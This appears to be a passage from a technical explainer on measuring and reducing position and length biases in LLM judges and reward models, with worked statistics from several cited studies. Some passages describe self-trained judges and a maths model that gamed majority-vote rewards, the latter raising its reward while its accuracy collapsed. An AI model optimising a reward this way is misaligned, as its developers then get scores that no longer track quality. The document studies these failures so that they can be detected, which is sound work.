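In the fixed order, the evaluator seemed to peak at epoch 2 and then lose a third of its accuracy. The first version attributed this to overfitting and credited the learning-rate schedule, which controls the size of the training updates, with preserving the peak. The order-independent figures show no peak and rise by 1.6 points over five epochs, each with a 95% confidence interval of about one point either way. The apparent peak and decline tracked the part of accuracy that depends on order, so selecting the checkpoint with the highest fixed-order accuracy meant selecting the one with the strongest position bias.

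Accuracy during training was already available and more reliable, because the two replies were swapped at random half the time. The swapping balanced out the lean towards the first reply, which had inflated accuracy on the fixed-order test. Accuracy on the shuffled pairs rose steadily from 60% to 69.9%. The first version wrongly treated this figure as artificially low, by about 31 points at the supposed peak.

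Despite the shuffling, the order part reached 1.26 before falling close to zero. Randomising the training order therefore does not replace testing each checkpoint in both orders.

This case is limited evidence about judges. The evaluator is tiny, reads the frozen states of one family of models and writes no reasoning. Kirin trained it once, on one dataset, with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. The arithmetic applies to any pairwise scorer, but a language-model judge may not show the same size of bias or the same rise and fall over five epochs.

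### Do flips come from bias or from guessing?

In *J4R*, a paper on training judges for reasoning problems, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared 11 judges on JudgeBench and on three benchmarks of ordinary chat, long answers and summaries. Each of JudgeBench's 350 pairs contains a correct and an incorrect answer to a difficult question. The judges' verdicts were much less consistent across the two orders on JudgeBench than on the other benchmarks. The researchers concluded that judges facing hard problems often guess at random instead of assessing the answers.

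Some of their results fit this explanation very well. For a second benchmark, ReasoningJudgeBench, they report both position-consistent accuracy and consistency, the share of pairs for which the judge picks the same winner in both orders. Subtracting position-consistent accuracy from consistency gives the share of pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders. The table compares this share for four general-purpose models from 2024 and early 2025 with a coin toss's.

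| Judge | Right twice | Wrong twice | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.3% | 24.6% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 28.3% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.5% | 14.4% | 27.1% |
| o1 | 73.1% | 14.4% | 12.5% |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is within about one percentage point of the coin toss on every outcome. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 have nearly the same flip rate, but GPT-4o was wrong in both orders on almost twice as many pairs, so the flip rate is a poor guide to a judge's overall quality.

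A constant position bias can also produce more flips on harder problems, because differences in content are smaller and the order part decides more of the verdicts. Suppose the order part is always +0.5 and the content part has a standard deviation of 1. If the content part averages 2, as it might on easy pairs, order decides the winner on 6% of pairs. If it averages 0.3, order decides 37%. In both cases, all the flips favour the first position.

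The direction of the flips helps to separate the two explanations. F and S should be about equal if the judge guesses evenly, and very unequal if it has a consistent position bias. The consistency figures in the table combine F and S, so they can't show which explanation applies to J4R's judges.

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the two counts separately. The researchers used SummEval, a dataset of news summaries with human ratings, to build 1,000 pairs of summaries of the same article. Three models judged each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. The last column below is calculated from the paper's counts. Apart from sampling error, 50/50 guessing adds equally to F and S, so it can account for at most twice the smaller count.

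| Judge | First summary twice | Second summary twice | Other order-dependent pairs | Flips that even guessing could explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 | at most 2 of 795 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 | at most 54 of 300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 | at most 76 of 106 |

The "other" pairs are probably those on which the judge declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other.

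Swapping the order changed Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs, and on 794 of those it picked the second summary both times. Guessing evenly between the two positions is not a credible explanation for that imbalance. GPT-4o-mini also leaned strongly towards the second summary, which is a further reason to doubt the "strong primacy effect" that *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports for it, although the same model could favour different positions on different tasks.

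The result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is less clear. Zhang and colleagues describe it as effectively unaffected by position, because the uncertainty range of their bias estimate includes zero. But if the judge favored neither position, a split as uneven as 38 to 68 would occur by chance only about once in 200 tests. This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because the 1,000 pairs come from only 100 articles and are not fully independent. If the bias is real, it is small, because the difference of 30 pairs is about 3% of the test set.

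An uneven split rules out 50/50 guessing but doesn't explain why the judge relied on position. Claude Haiku 4.5 might have rated most pairs of summaries as nearly equal and picked the second to break the tie. It might also have picked the second summary even when the first was clearly better. A developer could check by counting flips only on pairs where the human raters agreed strongly. If the judge still favors the second position on those pairs, its bias is overriding differences that people can see.

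Zhang and colleagues estimate the strength of the lean with a statistical model that resembles the split into content and order. It describes each judge by the log-odds of choosing answer A over answer B, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

log-odds with A first = 2θ + 2β

log-odds with B first = 2θ − 2β

Here θ is the preference for answer A because of its content, and β is the preference for the first position. Half the sum of the two equations is θ, and half their difference is β. With only one order, a developer observes θ + β and can't tell how much comes from each source.

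The estimates of β were −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For two equally good summaries, these imply odds of about 110 to 1, 3 to 1 and 1.2 to 1 in favour of the second. These values are approximate. In a simulation with a known β of 2.0, the method's estimate was 1.40, so it may understate strong biases. The raw counts are firmer evidence because they don't depend on the fitted model.

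Random variation can also inflate the flip rate. A judge that picks the better answer with probability 0.9 in either order will give two different winners on 18% of pairs, without any position bias. To measure this background rate, a developer can run the same order twice and count the disagreements. The position effect is the flip rate minus the background rate. Even systems that are supposed to be deterministic may produce a few disagreements. When Kirin repeated an evaluation with the same settings, 311 of 8,552 scores changed sign. Most of these were close to zero, and rounding in the computation was a plausible cause.

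### Two controls

The first control puts the same answer in both positions, so any preference must come from the position or its label. If the judge can declare ties, it should do so. If it must choose, its position bias is measured by how often it picks the first answer (the first-choice rate). The developer should use many different answers, because repeating one prompt measures only the judge's reaction to that prompt. With 200 answers, the standard error of the first-choice rate is at most 3.5 percentage points.

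Comparing identical answers reveals a judge's position bias but exaggerates its practical effect, because the answers don't differ in quality. A judge that picks the second of two identical answers 95% of the time may still choose correctly whenever one answer is clearly better. Finding out how often the bias changes the winner requires judging ordinary pairs in both orders.

Identical pairs can also enter a dataset by accident. Kirin's evaluator cut off conversations after 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). In HH-RLHF, the two conversations in a pair differ only in the final reply, so the cut can remove the difference. At that limit, 68 test pairs were identical. Swapping such a pair changes nothing, so a deterministic evaluator must choose the same position twice, and the pair counts as a flip. These pairs were 0.8% of Kirin's test set, but a developer should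 count them before interpreting a flip rate.

Pairs of near-identical answers also need to be judged in both orders. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test of whether judges favour Markdown formatting, in which the judge compares a plain answer with the same answer preceded by a bullet point. The test uses a fixed order, so a position bias would look like a formatting preference. Running both orders would separate the two effects.

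The second control is to rename the answers. The prompt that Zhang and colleagues used attributes the summaries to "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" and asks for a single letter. The second summary is always B, so Claude Haiku 4.5 may favour the second position, the letter B or both. Swapping the summaries can't show which, because the labels stay with the positions.

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* proposes showing each pair once with the labels A and B and once with 1 and 2, then measuring how often the two verdicts agree. Low agreement suggests that the labels influence the judge, provided that repeating the same prompt gives higher agreement. High agreement is harder to interpret, because a judge that always picks the second answer would also agree perfectly.

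A more informative design keeps the letters but exchanges them, so that the first answer is sometimes A and sometimes B. Let f_A be the first-choice rate when the first answer is called A, and f_B the rate when it is called B, with both orders of every pair included each time. If the two effects simply add, then

lean towards the first position = (f_A + f_B)/2 − 1/2

lean towards the letter A = (f_A − f_B)/2

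Suppose f_A is 10%. If f_B is also 10%, the judge favours the second position whatever its label. If f_B is 90%, the judge favours the letter B whatever its position. The design needs four judgements per pair, but a few hundred pairs are enough to detect effects of this size. The next section describes a test of image judges that also renames the labels.

Changing the labels may remove much of the bias if a judge favours a particular letter, but it won't help if the judge favours a position.

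### Training a judge to be consistent

*J4R* also introduces a training method that makes judges less sensitive to order. Ordinary GRPO treats the two orders of a pair as unrelated examples, even if both are in the training data. The new variant, Equivalent Initial State GRPO (EIS-GRPO), samples 32 judgements per pair, 16 in each order, and compares all 32 together.

Each judgement receives the sum of two advantages. The first compares its reward with the rewards of all 32 judgements, and the second compares it with those of the 16 in the same order. Suppose a judge favours the first position and is right in 14 of the 16 judgements with the better answer first, but in only 4 of the 16 with it second. Ignoring a small reward for correct formatting, a correct judgement has an advantage of +0.88 relative to all 32. Its advantage within its own order is +0.38 if the better answer was first and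 +1.73 if it was second. The totals are +1.26 and +2.61, so the update gives about twice as much weight to being right in the order where the judge is weak.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues trained several versions of an existing judge, CompassJudger-7B, on the same 10,000 pairs of answers to maths and reading questions. The table shows the results on JudgeBench. The last three columns are calculated from the reported position-consistent accuracy and consistency.

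| Training | Right twice | Wrong twice | Flipped | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting judge) | 49.1% | 19.7% | 31.1% | 64.7% |
| GRPO, better answer first in half the pairs | 52.0% | 21.4% | 26.6% | 65.3% |
| GRPO, both orders as separate examples | 51.7% | 26.0% | 22.3% | 62.9% |
| Joint comparison of all 32 only | 49.1% | 20.3% | 30.6% | 64.4% |
| EIS-GRPO | 56.9% | 24.3% | 18.9% | 66.3% |

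EIS-GRPO reduced flips the most and achieved the highest position-consistent accuracy. The joint comparison alone brought almost no improvement. The researchers think this is because it encourages correct judgements too little in the weaker order, where they are rare. The full method also seems to depend on the number of samples. With 16 or 24 judgements per pair instead of 32, it did no better on ReasoningJudgeBench than ordinary GRPO did on balanced data with 32.

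The gain in position-consistent accuracy, 7.7 points, is much larger than the gain in average accuracy, 1.6 points. With 350 pairs, the standard error of an average accuracy is about 2 points, so the smaller gain could be chance. Similarly, on the 1,483 pairs in ReasoningJudgeBench, position-consistent accuracy rose from 37.7% to 45.0%, but average accuracy rose only from 53.4% to 54.8%. Training mostly replaced verdicts that changed with the order with consistent ones, but a substantial share of those were wrong. On JudgeBench, the share of pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders rose by 4.6 points.

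Greater consistency is still useful, because a reward that changes with the order of the answers adds noise or bias to training. But it also makes the judge's errors harder to find. Without gold labels, a developer can spot a flipped pair and discard it or send it to a person, but can't distinguish a pair the judge gets wrong in both orders from one it gets right in both.

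## What can a majority vote across orderings detect, and what does it hide?

Collecting several verdicts on a pair in each order can show whether a judge is wavering or firmly prefers a position, which one verdict per order can't. A balanced vote, meaning a majority over equally many verdicts in each order, also largely cancels out a preference for one position. A developer without gold labels can therefore use it as a reference for the judge's single verdicts. But the vote still comes from the same judge, so it repeats any mistake that doesn't depend on order.

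### The audit step by step

1. Take a few hundred pairs and collect the same number of judgements in each order, say five and five, with the prompt and temperature that the judge will have in normal use.
2. Record which answer won each time, not which letter or position. The answer with more wins is the pair's balanced vote, and five wins each is a tie.
3. Collect one more verdict on each pair, in random order, and compare it with the vote. It has to be a new verdict, because one that already counted towards the vote is more likely to agree with it.
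4. Where the two disagree, count how often the single verdict chose the first position (D₁) and how often it chose the second (D₂).

If position has no influence, D₁ and D₂ should be about equal. If M pairs have a winner, and the winner came first in about half of the single comparisons, then

order gap, measured against the vote ≈ 2 × (D₁ − D₂) / M

Suppose 40 of 500 pairs tie. On the other 460, the single verdict disagrees with the vote 92 times, choosing the first position in 71 cases and the second in 21. The order gap is about 22 points, and the 71-to-21 split is more than five standard deviations from even. If random slips favor each position equally, they account for about 42 of the disagreements, and position accounts for the remaining 50.

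The first-choice rate would reveal the same lean with less work. The vote adds a list of pairs where order probably changed the outcome, which a person can read. Without gold labels, we can't tell which of these disagreements are errors. Labelling even a small sample of the pairs would show how often the vote itself is right.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* roughly estimates how many judgements a majority vote needs. In samples drawn from each question's 50 trials, 11 judgements were enough, on average, to reproduce the 50-trial majority 95% of the time, and the least stable questions needed 15. For the median question, only 4% to 6% of verdicts went against the majority, but for 28% of questions, more than 20% did. It therefore makes sense to start with a few judgements in each order and add more for contested pairs. These figures come from a small study and measure whether the vote is stable, not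 whether it is correct.

### Why nine votes in one order make the bias worse

Voting pushes a judge further in whichever direction it already leans. If each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of nine is right with probability

P = Σ C(9, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 5 to 9

Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when the better answer comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. The table compares a single verdict, nine votes in the same order, and ten votes split evenly between the orders. A tie counts as half right.

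| Method | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Nine votes in one order | 99.9% | 26.7% | 63.3% |
| Ten votes, five in each order | 86.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% |

When the better answer is second, each vote is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding votes makes a wrong majority more likely. The order gap grows from 50 to 73 points and average accuracy falls slightly, at nine times the cost. A developer who looked only at how strongly the votes agreed would think the judge had improved.

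The balanced vote is right 78.6% of the time, tied 15.8% and wrong 5.6%, whichever answer the dataset lists first. It works because the judge is right in more than half of its judgements (65%) across the two orders. With 50 votes in each order, the balanced vote would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

This arithmetic assumes that the judge has the same 90% and 40% chances on every pair and that each vote is independent. Many judges' verdicts vary less than that. One such judge might be right in both orders on 40% of pairs, pick the first answer in both orders on 50%, and be wrong in both orders on 10%. Its accuracies are also 90% and 40%, but it always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, so extra votes in one order change nothing. The balanced vote is right on 40% of pairs, wrong on 10% and tied on 50%.

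### When the ties are the signal

Suppose a judge has collapsed to one position and always picks the first answer. Each answer wins the five judgements in which it comes first and loses the other five, so every pair ties. With no winners to compare single verdicts with, D₁ and D₂ are both zero, as they would be for a flawless judge. Only the tie rate, the share of pairs without a winner, reveals the collapse. This could well happen in training, since many of the maths models that Mishra and colleagues trained shifted rapidly towards option A.

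The expected tie rates for ten votes, five in each order, are far apart:

| Judge | Tie rate |
|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time in both orders | 0.1% |
| Tosses a coin | 24.6% |
| Picks the first answer 95% of the time, whatever it contains | 64% |
| Always picks the first answer | 100% |

When a judge must pick a winner and each verdict on a pair is an independent draw, its tie rate can't exceed the coin toss's 24.6% unless order affects its choices. A clearly higher rate therefore proves that order matters on some pairs. The ceiling is 50% with one judgement in each order and 17.6% with ten, so more votes make the test more sensitive. Dropping the ties and analysing the rest would be a mistake with the third judge in the table, because the content of the answers played no part in choosing the winner in the roughly 36% of pairs that have one.

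A lower tie rate is ambiguous, because answers of similar quality also tie. *WARP* (2026), which compares systems that generate opinions for a population, counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order of the answers, and used the tie rate to measure position bias. The rate was 46% for Claude Sonnet 4 and, in two different settings, 63% and 71% for DeepSeek v3.2. If a judge has to pick a winner once in each order, choosing at random would produce ties 50% of the time, so Claude's ties may mean only that the answers were hard to tell apart. DeepSeek's rates are above 50%, which makes them better evidence of position bias, unless the judges could also declare ties themselves.

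### Rotating longer lists

With more than two answers, rotation takes the place of swapping. Four answers need four orders: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Every answer occupies every position once, so a judge that goes by position alone gives each answer one vote, whichever position it prefers. But rotation keeps most neighbours together. B directly follows A in three of the four orders, which matters if the judge compares each answer with the one before it. Adding the four reversed orders makes A directly follow B just as often, and the total of eight is still far fewer than the 24 possible orders.

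*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested the order of the scores a judge can choose from, rather than the order of rival answers. Judges rated one text at a time by choosing from a list of five described scores. For each text, six open-weight models gave ten scores with the list in balanced (rotated and reversed) orders, ten in random orders and ten in the usual order. The researchers averaged each set of ten and correlated the averages with human ratings on two datasets.

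Verdicts from balanced orders agreed detectably better with human judgments than verdicts from the fixed order in 8 of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and never detectably worse. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave 87%. Repeating the fixed order ten times gave 8%, but the judges ran at temperature zero for this comparison, so the repeats were nearly identical and the result mainly confirms that copying a vote adds no information.

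Random orders did about as well as exactly balanced ones in 10 of the 12 combinations, so a handful of random orders is a reasonable substitute when the list is long. With only two options, exact balance takes no extra work, so there is little reason to randomize. An instruction to ignore the order of the options left the bias at 99% of its original size.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues also found that small changes in average agreement can hide large changes in individual choices. When they ranked four answers by score, switching from the fixed order to balanced orders changed the top answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least position bias, changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts.

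### What rotation is worth when the judge picks an image

*When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) measured how much voting and rotation help when a judge chooses what a user receives. The test used 300 prompts for images of everyday scenes and customs in ten countries, with three or four images for each prompt. Several people had rated how well each image matched its prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that reads both images and text, chose which image to return, once for each of three rotated orders of the images. Seo scored each choice by its gain, which is the chosen image's rating minus the average rating of all the images for that prompt. That average is the expected rating of a random choice.

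The judge picked the first image in 48.8% of calls, against 27.8% for random choice. Its choice changed with the order on 59.7% of prompts. Always choosing the best-rated image would have gained 0.199, and the judge's results fell well short of that:

| Rule | Share of prompts | Gain over random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Use one order | 100% | 0.039 |
| Vote over three orders | 100% | 0.065 |
| Act only if at least two orders agree | 80.7% | 0.094 |
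| Act only if all three orders agree | 40.3% | 0.141 |
| Use one order on the prompts where the three don't all agree | 59.7% | −0.030 |

A judge that follows position alone can never be unanimous under rotation, because it picks a different image each time. Unanimity therefore separated the prompts on which Qwen3-VL-4B responded to the images from those on which position dominated, where the model did slightly worse than chance. The unanimous prompts weren't simply easier, since their best and worst images differed by 0.454 on average, compared with 0.404 for the rest, and a poor choice would have led to a larger loss.

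Voting doesn't change the choice on unanimous prompts, so all of its benefit came from prompts where the orderings disagreed. The figures in the table imply that it raised the gain on those prompts from −0.030 to about 0.01. The vote removed most of the harm but recovered little information about which image was best.

With four images, three rotations leave one image that never comes first, a serious handicap because this judge favors the first image. Seo added the missing rotation for the 200 prompts with four images. The full rotation confirmed the bias, with the judge picking the first image 52.5% of the time instead of the expected 25%. But it hardly improved the selection, since voting over four orders gained 0.061 on these prompts, compared with 0.055 over three. The judge chose the same image in all four orders on 27.5% of the prompts, where the gain was 0.127.

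Seo tested whether the judge favored the letter A by replacing the letters with two-character codes unrelated to order. The judge still picked the first image in 51.8% of calls, and its choice changed on 62.7% of prompts, so the preference was for the position itself. Asking for a single choice instead of a full ranking reduced the first-image rate only to 44.8%.

A larger model from the same family, Qwen3-VL-8B, picked the first image in 27.3% of calls, almost exactly the chance rate. Its choice still changed with the order on 43.0% of prompts, but its gain from a single order was 0.097. On the prompts where its three choices disagreed, the gain was 0.068, so discarding those prompts would mostly have removed good decisions. A developer who filters by unanimity has to check the rejected cases as well as the accepted ones, and repeat the check after changing the judge. Seo ran this comparison,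 the label test and the analysis of rejected prompts after seeing the main results, so they are exploratory.

### Errors that every vote shares

A balanced vote removes only what changes with the order. In the terms used for Kirin's evaluator, it averages out the order part of a score and keeps the content part, which can include other biases. If a judge prefers the longer answer, or a confident but wrong one, in both orders, every vote has the same error and the result is unanimous.

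Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much shared errors reduce the value of a panel. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The gold label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli marked each judge right or wrong on every item, computed the average correlation φ between the judges' errors, and converted it into an effective number of votes:

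effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With k = 9 judges and a correlation of φ = 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. A third of the items were drawn from those that divided people most, so some of the judges' "errors" match the view of a large human minority. But the panel was also equivalent to only 2.0 independent votes on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs.

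Repeated votes from one judge usually share even more errors, because the model has the same preferences each time. If ten repeats had an error correlation of 0.8, they would be equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), or 1.2 independent votes. Training the same model again with different random choices makes the votes somewhat more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges trained with GRPO that differed only in those random choices had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. The average across different models was 0.24, so votes from several models are stronger evidence, but the ten judges in that panel were still equivalent to only 3.5 independent votes.

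Treating each vote, rather than each pair, as the unit of analysis can change a conclusion. In one comparison of 100 pairs, the panel's 1,000 votes gave a test statistic of 2.03, just above the usual threshold of 1.96. Analyzing the same data by pair gave 1.52, which is below the threshold.

More judges can also make the result worse. On a second set of sentences, Kohli's panel was 77.7% accurate, while its best member alone reached 84.2%. Agreement between two judges also means little if they share the same fault. Seo paired Qwen3-VL-4B with SmolVLM2, a weaker model that chose one of the first two positions 93.3% of the time. Qwen's gain was −0.060 on the 59 prompts where the two agreed in a single order, and 0.064 where they disagreed.

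Agreement with CLIP, an older model that scores how well each image matches a text, had the opposite effect. CLIP scores one image at a time, so it can't have a position bias. Qwen gained 0.099 where it agreed with CLIP and lost 0.018 where it didn't. For text, a scalar reward model could serve as a similar check on position, but it might share the judge's length bias.

### Turning votes into training labels

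Votes can also replace gold labels in training. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, train a judge on labels that it produces itself. For each pair, the judge writes eight judgements, which count −1 if they prefer answer 1 and +1 if they prefer answer 2. The method combines them with the labels it gave the same pair earlier in training:

label = sign of (mean of the eight current verdicts + mean of the pair's past labels)

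A verdict earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and −1 if it contradicts it. If the votes sum to zero, the pair has no label and its verdicts earn no reward. Matching verdicts whose written critiques most resemble the others earn an extra 0.1.

Suppose six of the eight verdicts prefer answer 1, but all the past labels favoured answer 2. The current mean is −0.5 and the past mean is +1, so the new label is answer 2. This memory steadies the labels. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter judge, removing it lowered average accuracy by 3.2 points, more than removing any other component. But the memory also makes early mistakes hard to correct. As long as the past labels all agree, even a unanimous vote for the other answer can cancel the label but not reverse it.

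Liang and colleagues report position-consistent accuracy for judges built on Qwen3-4B:

| Training | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 50.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with gold labels | 71.4% | 51.1% |
| ConsistRM | 74.2% | 56.1% |

The RewardBench result is more reliable than the JudgeBench result because RewardBench has 2,985 pairs and JudgeBench has only 350, which gives each JudgeBench figure a standard error of about 2.7 points. On RewardBench, ConsistRM's advantage over training with gold labels was mostly in consistency, since ordinary accuracy was nearly the same (80.3% and 80.0%). If those figures come from randomly ordered pairs, the flip rate was about 18% before training, 17% after training with gold labels and 12% after ConsistRM.

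Plain majority voting, without the memory or the critique reward, reached 52.3% on JudgeBench with the same model. With the larger Qwen3-8B, it reached 56.8%, almost the same as ConsistRM's 56.9%.

The improvement in consistency is somewhat surprising, because the described procedure collects all eight votes without swapping the answers, so the labels would come from a fixed-order vote. For the judge that is right 90% of the time with the better answer first and 40% with it second, eight such votes, before any memory is used, would almost always give the right label when the better answer is first. When it is second, they would give the wrong label, which favours the first position, 59% of the time, no label 23% of the time and the right label 17% of the time.

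GRPO then reinforces the majority verdict. *JURY-RL* (2026) derives that, with majority-vote rewards, verdicts that match the label get a positive advantage and the rest get a negative one, whether or not the label is right. If six of eight verdicts wrongly choose the first answer, training makes that choice more likely. Shuffling the training pairs does not prevent this. It keeps gold-label training from rewarding a position shortcut because a gold label stays with the better answer when the order changes. But a label from a fixed-order vote can move with the position, and the pushes towards the first position then add up across the dataset.

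In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a small model trained on its own majority answers to maths questions ended up answering "1" to almost everything. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. A judge has only two possible verdicts, so it could agree with itself even more easily by always naming the same position.

ConsistRM didn't collapse in this way. The accuracy of its labels rose from 80.25% to 91.5% during training, and retraining without the wrong labels changed average accuracy only from 73.5% to 73.3%. One reason may be that Qwen3-4B wasn't strongly biased to begin with. The procedure also relied partly on human labels, because the developers used gold labels to leave out training pairs that the model already judged correctly eight times out of eight. About 9.5% of labels were wrong late in training, but the developers don't report which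 position those labels favoured. If they all favoured the first position, and the better answer came first in half the pairs, 19% of labels would be wrong when the better answer came second.

A developer can reduce this risk without collecting more judgements by taking four of the eight in each order. For the 90% and 40% judge, again before any memory, the labels would be right on 73% of pairs, missing on 20% and wrong on 6%, compared with 58%, 12% and 30% for fixed-order votes on a balanced dataset. A collapsed judge would produce only ties, so training would not reward its bias, but the judge would also have nothing to learn from. *TRUER* (2026) notes this drawback for any method that only rejects bad majorities. The developer would then need labels from outside the judge.

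## How do you tell a length shortcut from a sound preference for fuller answers?

A judge that always picks the longer answer passes every order test. Swapping two answers doesn't change their lengths, so the judge picks the same one both times. Its order gap and flip rate are zero, and its balanced votes are unanimous. If the better answer is longer in 60% of pairs, the judge is right in both orders on 60% of them, far above the 25% expected from random guessing. Training a judge for consistency across orders doesn't penalize this rule.

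A length shortcut is a preference for the longer of two answers when their content is equally good. Length and quality often change together, so the tests below differ mainly in how well they hold quality fixed. Most published evidence is about scalar reward models, whose scores are easy to compare with length, but the same tests work on a pairwise judge's verdicts.

### Correlating reward with length

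The simplest test is to score many answers and correlate score with length. If the answers come from different prompts, the result can be badly misleading. Suppose a reward model gives about 3 points to any answer about the capital of France and about 6 to any explanation of how vaccines work. The explanations are much longer, so the correlation across all the answers is strongly positive, even if length makes no difference among answers to the same question. Sampling many answers to each prompt, computing the correlation separately for each prompt, and averaging the results avoids this problem.

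In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured both the pooled and the within-prompt correlation between length and score in five reward models. Four are recent and strong, and the fifth, built on the small language model DeBERTa, is older and much weaker. Each model scored 64 answers to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. Ignoring sign, the pooled correlation averaged 0.32 and the within-prompt correlation 0.10. A correction from earlier work, which subtracts an estimated length effect from the scores, cut the pooled average to 0.04. But the within-prompt average was then 0.12, and the number of models with a negative within-prompt correlation had risen from one to four. A developer who checked only the pooled figure would have thought the correction had solved the problem.

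The average within-prompt correlation is also precise. With 64 answers per prompt and no real relationship between length and score, a single prompt's correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.13, so the average over 512 prompts has a standard error of about 0.006. But even a precise correlation isn't enough to identify a shortcut, because if longer answers to a prompt tend to be better, a perfect judge's scores will rise with length too.

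The correlation is more useful for comparing versions of one model on the same answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some of the training pairs. The table gives the correlation across 17,104 test answers and the loss of accuracy.

| Share of labels swapped | Correlation of reward with length (Pearson) | Fall in accuracy |
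|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | – |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 0.22 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 0.29 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 0.15 | 17.4 points |

Up to 30%, the correlation nearly doubled while accuracy fell by less than 5 points. As the labels became less informative about quality, the model's scores correlated more strongly with length.

The paper describes the correlation as rising from 0.16 to 0.39, but it is comparing two different statistics. The 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. The 0.39, for the model trained with half the labels swapped, is a Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings. A curved relationship or a few extreme scores are likelier causes of that model's low Pearson correlation than Wu's explanation, that its scores are bunched near zero, because shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't change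 a Pearson correlation.

The Spearman figure is still striking, because swapping half the labels makes them pure noise. Length may have an effect because it is very easy to read from a model's internal states. When Fein and colleagues trained simple classifiers on those states to separate verbose from concise answers, they ranked a verbose answer above a concise one 84% to 100% of the time. But this doesn't explain why a model trained on noise would favour long answers over short ones. Wu's correlations are also pooled across conversations, so part of their size may reflect differences between prompts.

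A single correlation is also a good summary only if score changes with length in a roughly straight line. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* by training a small network to predict a reward model's score from an answer's length alone. The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in places fell slightly. A test on answers of 200 to 400 tokens could therefore find almost no correlation in a model that strongly favours 80-token answers over 20-token ones. The curve doesn't hold quality fixed either, so it may partly reflect very short answers that deserve their low scores. Before relying on a correlation, a developer should plot the average score for each range of lengths.

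### How often is the longer answer right?

The accuracy of always picking the longer answer shows how much a judge could gain from the length shortcut on a particular dataset, and measuring it requires no model. It was 58% on the HH-RLHF test pairs that Zhao and colleagues used. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports the figures for three training sets of answers to questions about images: 67.8% for RLHF-V, 59.8% for VLFeedback and 31.5% for POVID. Always picking the shorter answer would be right on up to 68.5% of POVID pairs, so a reward model trained on them could learn to favour shorter answers.

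This test describes the data but doesn't show whether a model learned the rule. An overall figure near 50% can also hide opposite patterns. If the better answer is longer in 75% of coding pairs and 25% of chat pairs, a judge could learn a different length rule for each. The figure should be computed separately for each type of task.

### The length gap

The length gap compares a judge's accuracy on two groups of pairs. Let a_L be its accuracy when the better answer is longer and a_S its accuracy when the better answer is shorter:

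length gap = a_L − a_S

Suppose the better answer is longer in 60% of pairs, and a judge is right on 90% of those and 50% of the rest. Its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%, and its length gap is 40 points. A judge that is right on 74% of each group has the same accuracy and no gap. If the two groups were the same size, the first judge's accuracy would be 70%.

These numbers could arise if the judge picks the longer answer regardless of content on 40% of pairs and is 83% accurate on the other 60%. It would then be right on 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.83 = 90% of pairs when the better answer is longer, and 0.6 × 0.83 = 50% when it is shorter. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of this 40-point gap is 2.8 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

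The length gap is harder to interpret than the order gap because it compares different pairs of answers, which may differ in difficulty, while the order gap compares the same pair in both orders. When the shorter answer is better, the longer one may contain a subtle error among many correct details, so even a judge with no preference for length could make more mistakes on those pairs.

Biased labels also distort the length gap. Suppose the longer answer is better in half of all pairs, but annotators mislabel 20% of the pairs where the shorter one is better. They then prefer the longer answer in 60% of all pairs. A perfect judge agrees with them on 50/60, or 83%, of those pairs and on all the others, so it has a length gap of −17 points and seems to favour short answers. A judge that copies the annotators' bias exactly has a gap of zero. The length gap therefore measures a judge's preference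 for length relative to the annotators' preference.

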